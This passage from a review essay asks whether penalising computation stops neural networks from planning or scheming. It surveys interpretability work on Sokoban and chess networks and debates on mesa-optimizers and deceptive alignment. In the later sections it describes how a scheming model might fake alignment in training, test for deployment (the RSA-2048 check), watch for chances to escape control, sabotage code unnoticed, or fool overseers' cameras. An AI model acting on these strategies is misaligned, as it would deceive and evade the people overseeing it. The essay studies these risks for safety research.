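The random changes varied widely in their effect, but the probe directions worked better in every case. Bush and colleagues also examined 50 copies of the network saved early in training. The more accurately the probes read a plan from a copy, the more that copy gained from extra time. This links the plans to the behaviour that Guez and colleagues had measured.

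These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on hard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the direction planned for a box, the network pushed it in the new direction 49% of the time. When they tried all three other directions, at least one worked without obviously ruining the level 82.5% of the time. If they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

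They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They found strong evidence of plans but very little evidence of search. They could not find a stored value for each candidate plan, and the extra time a level needed did not match the number of positions that the route-finding algorithm A* examined on it. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, since it might search in a way their tests did not detect.

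### How the network builds its plan

A year later Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers identified 59 that store planned paths, most of them for one direction each. In a channel for moving boxes right, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right.

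The weights that process the board start short paths next to boxes and targets. The weights between the channels then extend each path by about one square per pass. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path until it disappears and another can replace it. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

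When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 path channels at each step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately. Making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board.

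They concluded that this network is a mesa-optimizer, and therefore that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The case for calling its computation a search is stronger than it was in 2024, because the network is now known to hold competing paths and eliminate all but one. But it compares them crudely, by which path has the stronger signal at a square, and that signal does not measure how good the path is under the training reward.

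Taufeeque and colleagues studied path length in a version of the game that deducts 0.1 points for each move, so a shorter path earns more. The network's path channels do not record length, but it usually takes the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect box and target first. The researchers used this growth process to make the network choose the longer of two paths. The network's behaviour reflected the penalty on moves in training, although its internal measure of a good path did not.

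They describe this difference from the training reward as benign. We can learn little from it about whether such a network could acquire a harmful goal, since in every training level the network earned reward by getting boxes onto visible targets, and it does that. The network's design also helped, because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

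### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test of whether stored heuristics can replace planning, because so much search is done in advance, during training. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. Its network learns to predict which moves the search will favour over a very large number of positions, and so stores the results of that search in its weights. The network could in principle have learned only patterns that usually go with good moves.

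In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a chess network without its tree search, so that it chose each move after a single pass through 15 layers. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, each with one winning line of play. The player makes the first and third moves in a line, and the opponent makes the second.

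The researchers' main test was activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both boards. Then they reran it on the original board, but replaced the activity for one square with that square's activity from the changed board. If the output changed a great deal, the network was using information held at that square.

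In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than almost any other. Copying it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle averaged 0.55.

The network is a transformer, which passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, as a player does when choosing a move for what it makes possible later. This link is one of about 1.5 million attention values for each position, but setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network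 with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares several. They also chose positions in which looking ahead was likely to be useful. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) addressed the first limitation with 609 puzzles that had alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it had considered both. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but the signal for the seventh was weak, and the network seems to look ahead no further than about that move.

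So a network with a fixed amount of computation still does its own look-ahead during play, even after learning from the results of a much larger search. Precomputation on this scale did not make planning unnecessary. However, training did not penalize the network for keeping its look-ahead, and the only pressure against it was that other computations could have used the same 15 layers.

### Heuristics that override the plan

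The same network sometimes finds the winning move and then plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output step to each of its layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the last layer did not, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

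Look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move still mattered, and probes could still read the move. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of those the network forgot required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from favouring safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

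People in the experiment by Huys and colleagues made a similar mistake when they chose a losing move because it had often led to something good. In both cases, a habit that is usually right overrode a correct calculation. Cautious, rule-like behaviour is therefore poor evidence that training has removed planning. The network may still contain a working look-ahead procedure that another part overrides, and Sandmann and colleagues needed only a modest intervention to bring it out.

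Their measurements also bear on the idea of rewarding a network for answering after as few layers as possible. They had versions of the network that stopped at each layer play one another, and rated them on the Elo scale that chess players use:

| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 6 of 15 | 993 |
| 12 of 15 | 1,117 |
| 13 of 15 | 1,356 |
| 14 of 15 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

Layers seven through twelve add only 124 points, and the last three layers add 1,151. The attention head that links the third move to the first is in the thirteenth layer. The last layer alone adds roughly 600 points, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about the equivalent of one win in 32 games. If developers penalized this network for using layers, it would lose most of its strength along with its look-ahead. A network trained under such a penalty from the start might arrange its computation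 differently, so these figures probably overstate the loss.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models are harder to study, because nobody can list the possible moves or say which one is best. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic examined in 2025 how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

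The model was therefore choosing the end of the line first and writing towards it. A language model mostly learns by predicting the next word, which gives it little reason to plan, but a poem is one case where an early choice helps to predict a later word. The experiment does not show the model comparing whole lines by how good they would be, or keeping a goal beyond the couplet. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind hold only for the text the researchers examined, whereas an explanation based on the weights, like theirs, covers every input.

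### Paying for time to think

Training does not push an ordinary network to save computation, because the loss does not depend on how much it uses. The Sokoban network also does a fixed amount of computation per move, but it can get more by making more moves, and it loses 0.1 points for each one. Its designers meant this penalty to encourage short solutions, but it also penalizes extra computation.

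The network often took extra steps even though they lost points. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in their 2024 study that the player sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, which makes no progress on the board. They collected 13,702 of these circles and tested whether the network was using them to gain time to compute.

The network's plans were worse than usual when a circle began. On a scale from 0 to 100, the probe's predictions scored 51 at the start of a circle and 68 at comparable moments elsewhere. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Replacing a circle with the same number of idle steps left the network's later moves unchanged for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

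A rough calculation shows why the habit of waiting persists despite the penalty. A network that fails a level misses the 10 points for finishing and keeps losing 0.1 points per move until the limit of 120 moves. A typical solution takes about 30 moves, so failing loses about 10 + 9 = 19 points, ignoring the points for individual boxes and the lower weight that training gives to later rewards. Six extra steps at the start lose 0.6 points but raise the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, which is worth about 0.9 points per level. A larger penalty per step would also make failing worse, so on these figures waiting on every level stops being worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds about 0.27 points per step. The threshold would be higher for a network that waited only on difficult levels.

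Taufeeque and colleagues also varied the penalty for taking time to think. They added an action for standing still and trained new networks with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points for it, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. As the penalty for standing still fell, the networks stood still in place of making many of the circles. The total number of steps they spent on circles and standing still stayed about the same or fell slightly, presumably because they already had most of the thinking time that was useful. Because none of the penalties was higher than the original, the experiment gives no direct evidence about how large a penalty would make a network give up planning and rely on heuristics.

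Most of the benefit from the extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then held up on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network developed better heuristics for when to take its time on medium levels.

### A network that learns when to plan

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) designed a task to study the trade-off between planning and acting. Their network moved through a maze to reach a reward, and at any point it could stop to imagine a sequence of moves, which took time it could have spent moving. Training rewarded it only for what it collected, so it had to learn when planning was worth the delay.

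The network learned to plan when planning helped, and its thinking times varied in a similar way to those of people doing the same task. The sequences it simulated also resembled bursts of activity in the rat hippocampus that look like runs along possible routes. When the network planned, it gave up whatever it could otherwise have been doing, as a forager did when stopping to think during the day. This makes its situation closer to that of a human ancestor than a penalty on each operation would.

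But Jensen and colleagues had built the ability to imagine moves into the network, so their result concerns how a system uses planning once it can plan. The Sokoban and chess networks show that training can produce that ability. Together with the circles in Sokoban, the result from Jensen and colleagues suggests that a network trained with a moderate time penalty learns to save its planning for the decisions where it matters.

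### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A length penalty is the most direct way to make longer working reduce the reward.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers whether a penalty on computation would remove a dangerous kind of planning called scheming, in which a model performs well in training to protect its own long-term goals. This is much like the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on scheming, had counted the extra reasoning it requires as one of the main objections to the idea that models would scheme. The post expresses doubt that this objection matters for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which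 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

The post's first prediction concerns a model that already begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming. If that model were trained about as much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with a mild length penalty, the post gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive. One reason is that the training method leaves a good deal of slack, so a model can keep doing unnecessary things without losing much reward. The other is that the method explores poorly, so the model rarely tries reasoning without the scheming.

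For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token reduces the reward by 0.00001. Then 5,000 tokens of working reduce it by 0.05, and a scheming passage of 100 tokens reduces it by 0.001. If the model gets half its answers right, the reward for one answer typically differs from the average by about 0.5 because of chance. Training would need roughly 500,000 answers with the passage, and as many without it, before the difference in average reward was as large as the typical error due to chance. If the model always writes the passage, there are no answers without it to compare.

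The steady push of a penalty would eventually outweigh such random changes, but according to the post, R1's reinforcement learning lasted only about 10,000 steps. Over that many steps, pushes one-thousandth the size of the typical random change would add up to about a tenth of the random changes' combined effect.

Useful planning survives a mild length penalty for a different reason, which is that it adds more to the expected reward than the penalty subtracts. Suppose the model spends 300 tokens comparing two approaches, and this raises its chance of a correct answer by two percentage points. The comparison adds 0.003 to the penalty and 0.02 to the expected reward. Developers would have to raise the penalty nearly sevenfold to cancel that gain, and a 5,000-token answer would then lose a third of a point. A penalty that large would shorten all of the model's reasoning, not only its planning.

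If the post is right, we can infer little about scheming from a mild length penalty. Scheming could persist under the penalty even if its benefits didn't justify the extra computation, and the absence of scheming in current models would need another explanation.

### Why the post expects little scheming anyway

The post also offers other explanations. Most of what a reasoning model knows comes from learning to predict human text. Training the base model took terabytes of text, but a few megabytes of examples can then teach it to reason. Reinforcement learning therefore changes the model fairly little, and its written reasoning stays close to the way people write when they solve problems. People seldom plot against an examiner while working on a mathematics problem, so the model's reasoning would seldom include plotting either.

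The same weights also produce short answers, short reasoning and long reasoning, so a model that behaves well in one is likely to behave well in the others. Most of the training improves the model's skill at the tasks, and very little of it concerns what the model is trying to achieve. For these reasons, the post lowers its estimate of the chance of scheming in the first systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold from about 25% to about 15%, which it still describes as high.

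The post makes six predictions in all, and attaches each probability to a specific test instead of the broader claim behind it:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| A scheming passage already in a model's working survives a mild length penalty | 75% |
| If a model starts out always guessing how it will be graded, training improves the guesses but does not make its working look more malicious | 75% |
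| Rewriting a model's working in plain language every 1,000 steps or so barely harms its performance | 80% for current models, 50% for the first that speed up safety research tenfold |
| Training a model to behave well without reasoning makes it take at least 1.5 times as many examples to teach it to scheme when it reasons | 80% |
| Telling a model to think about how its training data came about does not make it learn faster | 90% |
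| Models from 2024 can follow the topics in over 99% of the working of ordinary models trained in 2025 and 2026 | 70% |

The third and sixth bear on whether a model's planning stays where people can read it. A commenter on the post cited evidence against the view behind them. As reinforcement learning went on, an experimental OpenAI model reasoned more often about how the reward worked, and its written reasoning became harder to understand. The commenter would bet that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not follow it.

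The post's author replied that these examples came from tests whose prompts hinted at breaking rules, and added "in regular training environments" to the claim that current models show no scheming. The commenter answered that some of the tests gave the model no goal or role at all. On this view, DeepSeek-R1 does not scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals yet, since developers have seldom trained models on tasks long enough to produce them. The two also disagreed about what counts as following a model's reasoning. Recognising the general topic of the reasoning is much easier than noticing that the model is sabotaging a piece of research.

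The commenter's evidence weakens one of the post's reasons for reassurance. If models' written working becomes less like human writing as reinforcement learning goes on, the habits of human writers give less protection in models with more of that training. The evidence does not test the first prediction, because it does not involve a length penalty.

### What a length penalty leaves uncounted

A length penalty applies only to the tokens a model produces, so it does not penalize planning done in forward passes that the model has to make anyway. Similarly, the Sokoban network refines its plan during moves that the solution requires.

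The post argues that powerful scheming probably needs more sequential steps than a single pass contains. The chess network gives some idea of what fits in one pass. It has 15 layers and looks about seven moves ahead, but chess has fixed rules and the network was trained on little else. Language models have more layers but use them for much more varied work. Later passes can also use the internal activity of earlier ones, so a plan doesn't have to fit within one pass.

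Whether a heavy length penalty would push planning into forward passes depends on how much planning those passes can hold and whether training teaches the model to plan there. Short plans don't need that pressure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming poem, it had chosen the second line's rhyme by the end of the first. The plan added no tokens to the poem, so a length penalty would not have discouraged it.

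## Which goals a planner short of computation ends up with

Premise 3 of the argument from human planning is that people have goals of their own, which differ from reproductive fitness. Few would dispute this premise, and it does not affect whether a penalty on computation prevents planning. But a penalty that fails to prevent planning may still change the planner's goals. Some researchers argue that it makes those goals worse, and others that it makes hidden goals less likely.

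### Goals worked out in advance

A planner can score well in training without pursuing the objective its developers score it on, like the imagined maze network that heads for the green arrow instead of the exit. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. The arrow is a proxy for the exit, a goal that correlates with the training objective during training but may not elsewhere.

Proxies can survive training because the base optimizer judges a planner only by its behaviour:

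θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the behaviour they produce, and E for an average over situations. In the first expression, the base optimizer picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the training objective, O_base. In the second, the planner picks the behaviour that scores best on its mesa-objective, O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects the base optimizer's choice only through behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training score equally on O_base.

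A penalty on running time favours planners that pursue a proxy over those that pursue the training objective itself. A planner with the training objective as its goal has to work out, each time it acts, how the things around it affect that objective. The base optimizer can do this work once and store the answer as a proxy goal. This precomputes the planner's goals rather than its actions, so the system still plans.

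Hubinger and colleagues argue that humans want food, resources, company and mates because these are fairly easy to pursue directly and our ancestors generally left more descendants if they pursued them. People who cared only about spreading their genes would have to derive the value of each of these things, which might take more computation than a brain could manage. Real children avoid stubbing a toe because it hurts, but a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury made it very slightly less likely to have children some twenty years later.

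A stored goal is useful only if the link between the proxy and the training objective is fairly stable, but a planner with a slightly wrong goal may still do better if it uses the computation it saves to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues expected the pressure towards proxies to be greater in complex environments, where there is more to derive and more proxies to choose from. Those environments also tend to favour planners.

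We can add a third system to the earlier illustration, in which a heuristic takes 100 operations and a planner takes 10,000 and earns five more points. Suppose that planner pursues a stored proxy. The new system pursues the training objective itself. It takes 16,000 operations, because it also has to work out what serves that objective, and earns seven points more than the heuristic. After the penalty, the scores are:

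| Penalty | Heuristic | Planner with a stored proxy | Planner with the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| One point per 5,000 operations | 0 | 3 | 3.8 |
| One point per 2,500 operations | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One point per 1,000 operations | −0.1 | −5 | −9 |

With no penalty or a light one, the best system is a planner with the objective its developers chose. With the heaviest penalty, the best system is the heuristic, as people who favour such penalties hope. With a penalty in between, the best system still plans but has a worse goal. This is why Hubinger and colleagues called a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It might make mesa-optimizers rarer but also make those that do appear more likely to be pseudo-aligned. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has measured how wide the middle range is for a real system.

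### Too little computation, or too little information?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, had made a similar argument a year earlier in the comments on Christiano's 2018 question about minimal circuits. Christiano blamed the daemons in Solomonoff induction on too much computation, and suspected that human evolution had a related problem. Dai replied that the problem in human evolution was too little computation. A human whose only goal was fitness could not have computed a good way to achieve it, so people have goals that would have been useful steps towards fitness in ancestral conditions, such as eating tasty food and making allies.

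Dai then used this to argue against the hope that minimal circuits would be free of daemons. Suppose we wanted the smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans in some range of environments. It would presumably pursue food and allies directly, because deriving them from fitness would take more gates. It would go on pursuing them if we moved it outside that range, so the smallest circuit would be a daemon.

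Christiano accepted the point as important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance in training, as eating leads to descendants. A downstream daemon pursues something that good performance leads to. It might, for example, predict well because only good predictors survive. Christiano had argued that a smaller circuit could skip the deliberation about whether to perform well, but this argument plausibly applied only to downstream daemons.

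He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with, because developers can test a system in a broad range of situations and see where its goal differs from theirs. A downstream daemon looks for the first opportunity to defect unnoticed, so ordinary tests may not reveal it. Dai was less reassured about upstream daemons, because developers who found such a problem might not know how to fix it, and less careful projects might overtake them in the meantime.

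Another commenter, Eli, doubted that human drives are evidence of any advantage of indirect goals. He thought that specifying goals takes up very little of a brain, and that someone could in principle build a fitness maximiser out of mammal-like parts. On this view, people have drives because of limits on what natural selection could find.

Hubinger and colleagues also support this kind of explanation. They point out that early humans could not have learned from their senses that DNA exists, so people who pursued genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of genes. That model would have taken up a lot of space in the genome, whereas food and pain relate directly to what people sense. They also argue that a search by small improvements tends to build simple parts first. A planner has no use for a model of how food leads to descendants until it has a model of how its actions lead to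 food, so proxies would come early and the training objective late, if at all.

All three explanations fit the human case, but only one, a shortage of computation, is related to a run-time penalty. Even that shortage was probably more like a fixed limit than a penalty that grew with time, because an hour of hard thought takes less than a kilocalorie of additional energy. Our ancestors had enough energy to think about fitness a little longer, but their brains may not have been able to reach a useful answer however long they thought. Human drives are therefore good evidence that a planner's goals can differ from what it was selected for, but only weak evidence that a run-time penalty widens the gap.

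Language models also have more relevant information than early humans did, because they learn from text that describes how developers train and score them. In 2023 Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what Hubinger meant by deceptive alignment, and it gave a broadly accurate answer. With this information, a model needs less computation to work out its training objective than an early human would have needed to work out genetic fitness, which weakens the pressure to adopt proxy goals. The same information makes it easier for a model to infer that it is in training and could protect a goal of its own by performing well.

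### Planners that hide their goals

*Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) argues against that last possibility: deceptive programs have to use computation to plan their deception, so training that favours programs using less computation may avoid selecting them.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) works this out by comparing three imaginary planners:

- The fast honest planner stores a proxy that matches the training objective well, and pursues it.
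- The fast deceptive planner stores the same proxy and a simple goal of its own. It first tests whether it is still in training. The example is a check for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor, so developers could not fake a positive result. It pursues the proxy until the test succeeds and its own goal afterwards.
- The slow deceptive planner stores only a simple goal of its own. Each time it runs, it reasons that it can serve this goal best in the outside world, that getting there requires doing well in training, and that it must therefore find out what training rewards.

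All three also store a general planning procedure and some useful knowledge. These are the same for each, so they cancel out and leave the following terms:

| Planner | Description length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | proxy | look up proxy + plan for the task |
| Fast deceptive | proxy + own goal + test for deployment | run the test + look up proxy + plan for the task |
| Slow deceptive | own goal + code that links the task to the outside world | link the two + plan for the outside world + work out the proxy + plan for the task |

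The fast deceptive planner is longer and slower than the honest one, so neither a length penalty nor a time penalty favours it. The slow deceptive planner always takes more time than the honest one, but it can be shorter, because a very simple goal may take fewer bits to store than a good proxy. Its total penalty is therefore lower only if storing the proxy adds more to the penalty than working it out every time.

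The result depends on how many bits of program length the penalty treats as equal to a given amount of running time. Suppose the honest planner's proxy takes 200 bits, while the slower, deceptive planner's own goal and linking code take 50 in total, saving it 150 bits. Under the speed prior of Filan and colleagues, which counts the logarithm of running time, running ten times as long adds only 3.3 bits to a planner's penalty, so the deceptive planner wins. If the penalty instead adds a fixed amount per operation, and the deceptive planner needs 10,000 more operations, the honest planner wins once each operation counts for more than 0.015 bits.

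The post's author thought that storing a fact would usually be more efficient than rediscovering it by search, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates along the way. The author's evidence is from chess engines, whose heuristics programmers have steadily improved. Matching a few years of those improvements would take an exponential increase in computing power. The author called the intuition vague and invited others to test it.

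The proposed training method is to give the network very little computation before each action, and to allow slightly more only if it can't learn the task. The deceptive planners have to solve the task in the same way as the honest one and also do something else, so the honest planner should be the first to fit within the limit. Developers already have some reason to train this way, because with a million units of computation they can make 250,000 training attempts at four units each, but only 200,000 at five.

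Hubinger objects that very small, fast networks may perform badly. In many experiments, as networks grow, their errors on new examples first fall, then rise to a peak at the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then fall again. Researchers call this double descent. The fastest network that fits the data would be at this peak. Rohin Shah replied that current models do not fit all their training data, so it is unclear how far this result applies to them.

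### What the comparison leaves out

The argument covers only one route to deception, in which training prefers a deceptive planner because of its length and speed. A network might also pick up a bad goal early on, before it knows it is in training, and start protecting that goal once it finds out. The post sets this possibility aside. The argument also fails for a network that can carry memories between episodes, because it could work out its strategy once and reuse it in every later episode.

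The "honest" planner may not be safe. Its proxy matches the objective in training but may fail elsewhere, which the post describes as still very worrying. In Christiano's terms, it may be an upstream daemon. Humans are much like this, since they plan openly for goals that used to go along with fitness. The pressure that makes it too slow to derive a proxy each time also makes it too slow to derive fitness each time. The argument against hidden goals and the argument for expecting proxies therefore both rest on a preference for storing goals. If a time penalty works as hoped, it would make planners more like humans in this respect.

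One commenter also objected that the three planners share a planning procedure that can take any goal, and that nobody knows how to train a network that separates planning from goals so cleanly. The author replied that every planner needs some minimum amount of machinery, and that the comparison holds however much that is. The same commenter described an agent that learns to guard diamonds, finds out that its overseers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras. The author conceded that the argument does not cover this case, in which the agent has no secret second objective.

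A third exchange was about how much time the slow planner loses. The objection was that a capable planner has to understand its surroundings anyway, so finding out what training rewards might take almost no additional computation. The author replied with the example of a chatbot that customers reward for being polite. An agent that simply wants to satisfy people notices that they like politeness, and is polite. An agent that wants paperclips first has to reason that it can't make many now and should please its overseers in the meantime, and only then notices that politeness pleases them. This additional reasoning may be short, but it always takes some time. Whether training can respond to such a small difference is a separate question.

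### How much computation does scheming take?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) tries to quantify the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do and other models do not. It lists three kinds. The schemer has to conclude that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check repeatedly whether it has a real chance to escape human control. And if it works against its developers before it has that chance, for example by hiding weaknesses in code, it has to avoid getting caught.

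He thought the first might well be easy for a sophisticated model, and the others harder. He compared the checking to deciding whether it is safe to steal in a heavily monitored country where the police set traps and control much of what you can find out. A schemer could skip the sabotage, but it might then help its developers make later escape harder.

For this estimate, Carlsmith counts only the computation a scheming model uses to decide to perform well. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and does fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the network cannot start on the task until it has decided, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. The benefit of scheming is that the model can have a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter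 model, so the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters.

The first share is a thousand times the second. For the schemer to come out ahead, training would have to care a thousand times more about a given percentage of parameters than about the same percentage of computation, and Carlsmith saw no reason to expect that. He called the calculation "very initial and hazy" and gave several reasons why it might not hold:

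- A network might do this reasoning in parallel with its work on the task, in which case it would lose little or no time.
- A recurrent network has more steps available than a single pass allows.
- A model with memory might decide once and remember the answer. The stored conclusion would then take up space, which reduces the saving from a simpler goal.

The last two points matter more for models that write out their reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper limit for one pass through Gemma 3 27B is close to Carlsmith's 10,000, and writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises it a thousandfold. If the model decides once and can refer back to the decision, ten steps are then about 0.0001% of the total, the same share as the parameters a simpler goal saves. This is a lower bound on the share, because the model may use far less than the upper limit, but it shows how strongly the estimate depends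 on the kind of network.

Both percentages are tiny, so their importance depends heavily on how much slack training leaves. Carlsmith thought differences this small could easily disappear among other influences, such as when developers stop training or how much room they allow for written reasoning. The predictions about length penalties on reasoning models raise the same doubt. Overall, he judged that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal, but that neither argument is very strong.

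### Would training leave a hidden goal alone?

A penalty on computation could also change a schemer's goals after it appears. Some researchers expect those goals to stop changing once the schemer performs well for instrumental reasons, because training can then no longer improve its behaviour. Carlsmith calls this the crystallization hypothesis and doubts it. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the man's brain to make him better at stacking. Carlsmith suspects that the man would end up loving well-stacked bricks and that his altruism would change.

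If training is sensitive to small savings in computation, this adds further pressure to change the schemer's goals, because a planner that simply wants to do the task well can skip the extra reasoning. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer might store the conclusion "do well in training", and that gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. This would be an example of Christiano's original intuition.

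Katja Grace, another AI researcher, also suggested to Carlsmith that a schemer's hidden goal might drift during training. Many long-term goals would give a schemer the same reason to perform well, so its behaviour in training would stay the same if its goal changed from making paperclips to making staples. The goal might drift towards whatever takes the least space to store, for example. A schemer that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, because its current goal would not survive training.

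Human evolution cannot settle any of this. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* includes the claim that natural selection may have put brains under something close to a speed prior, partly because brains keep memory next to the circuits that compute. Even if that is right, our ancestors did not know about natural selection, and it does not edit anyone's brain during their lifetime, so nobody could protect a goal by pretending to care about fitness until selection was over. Humans are at most upstream daemons, so their survival is no evidence that downstream daemons would survive the same pressure.

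Carlsmith uses human deception to judge how hard deception is. An innocent murder suspect can recall where they were that night, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep its details consistent. In his experience of the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, the deceptive roles are much harder to play. Yet people often deceive each other successfully, so the extra thinking can be worthwhile.

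If Byrnes is right that training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, children's development is closer to the relevant evidence. Children learn to behave well for parents and teachers while keeping some aims to themselves, even though hard thinking feels unpleasant. But they also come to share many of the values they first followed for a reward, as Carlsmith expects of his brick-stacker. Nobody has measured how much of that change comes from the effort of pretending.
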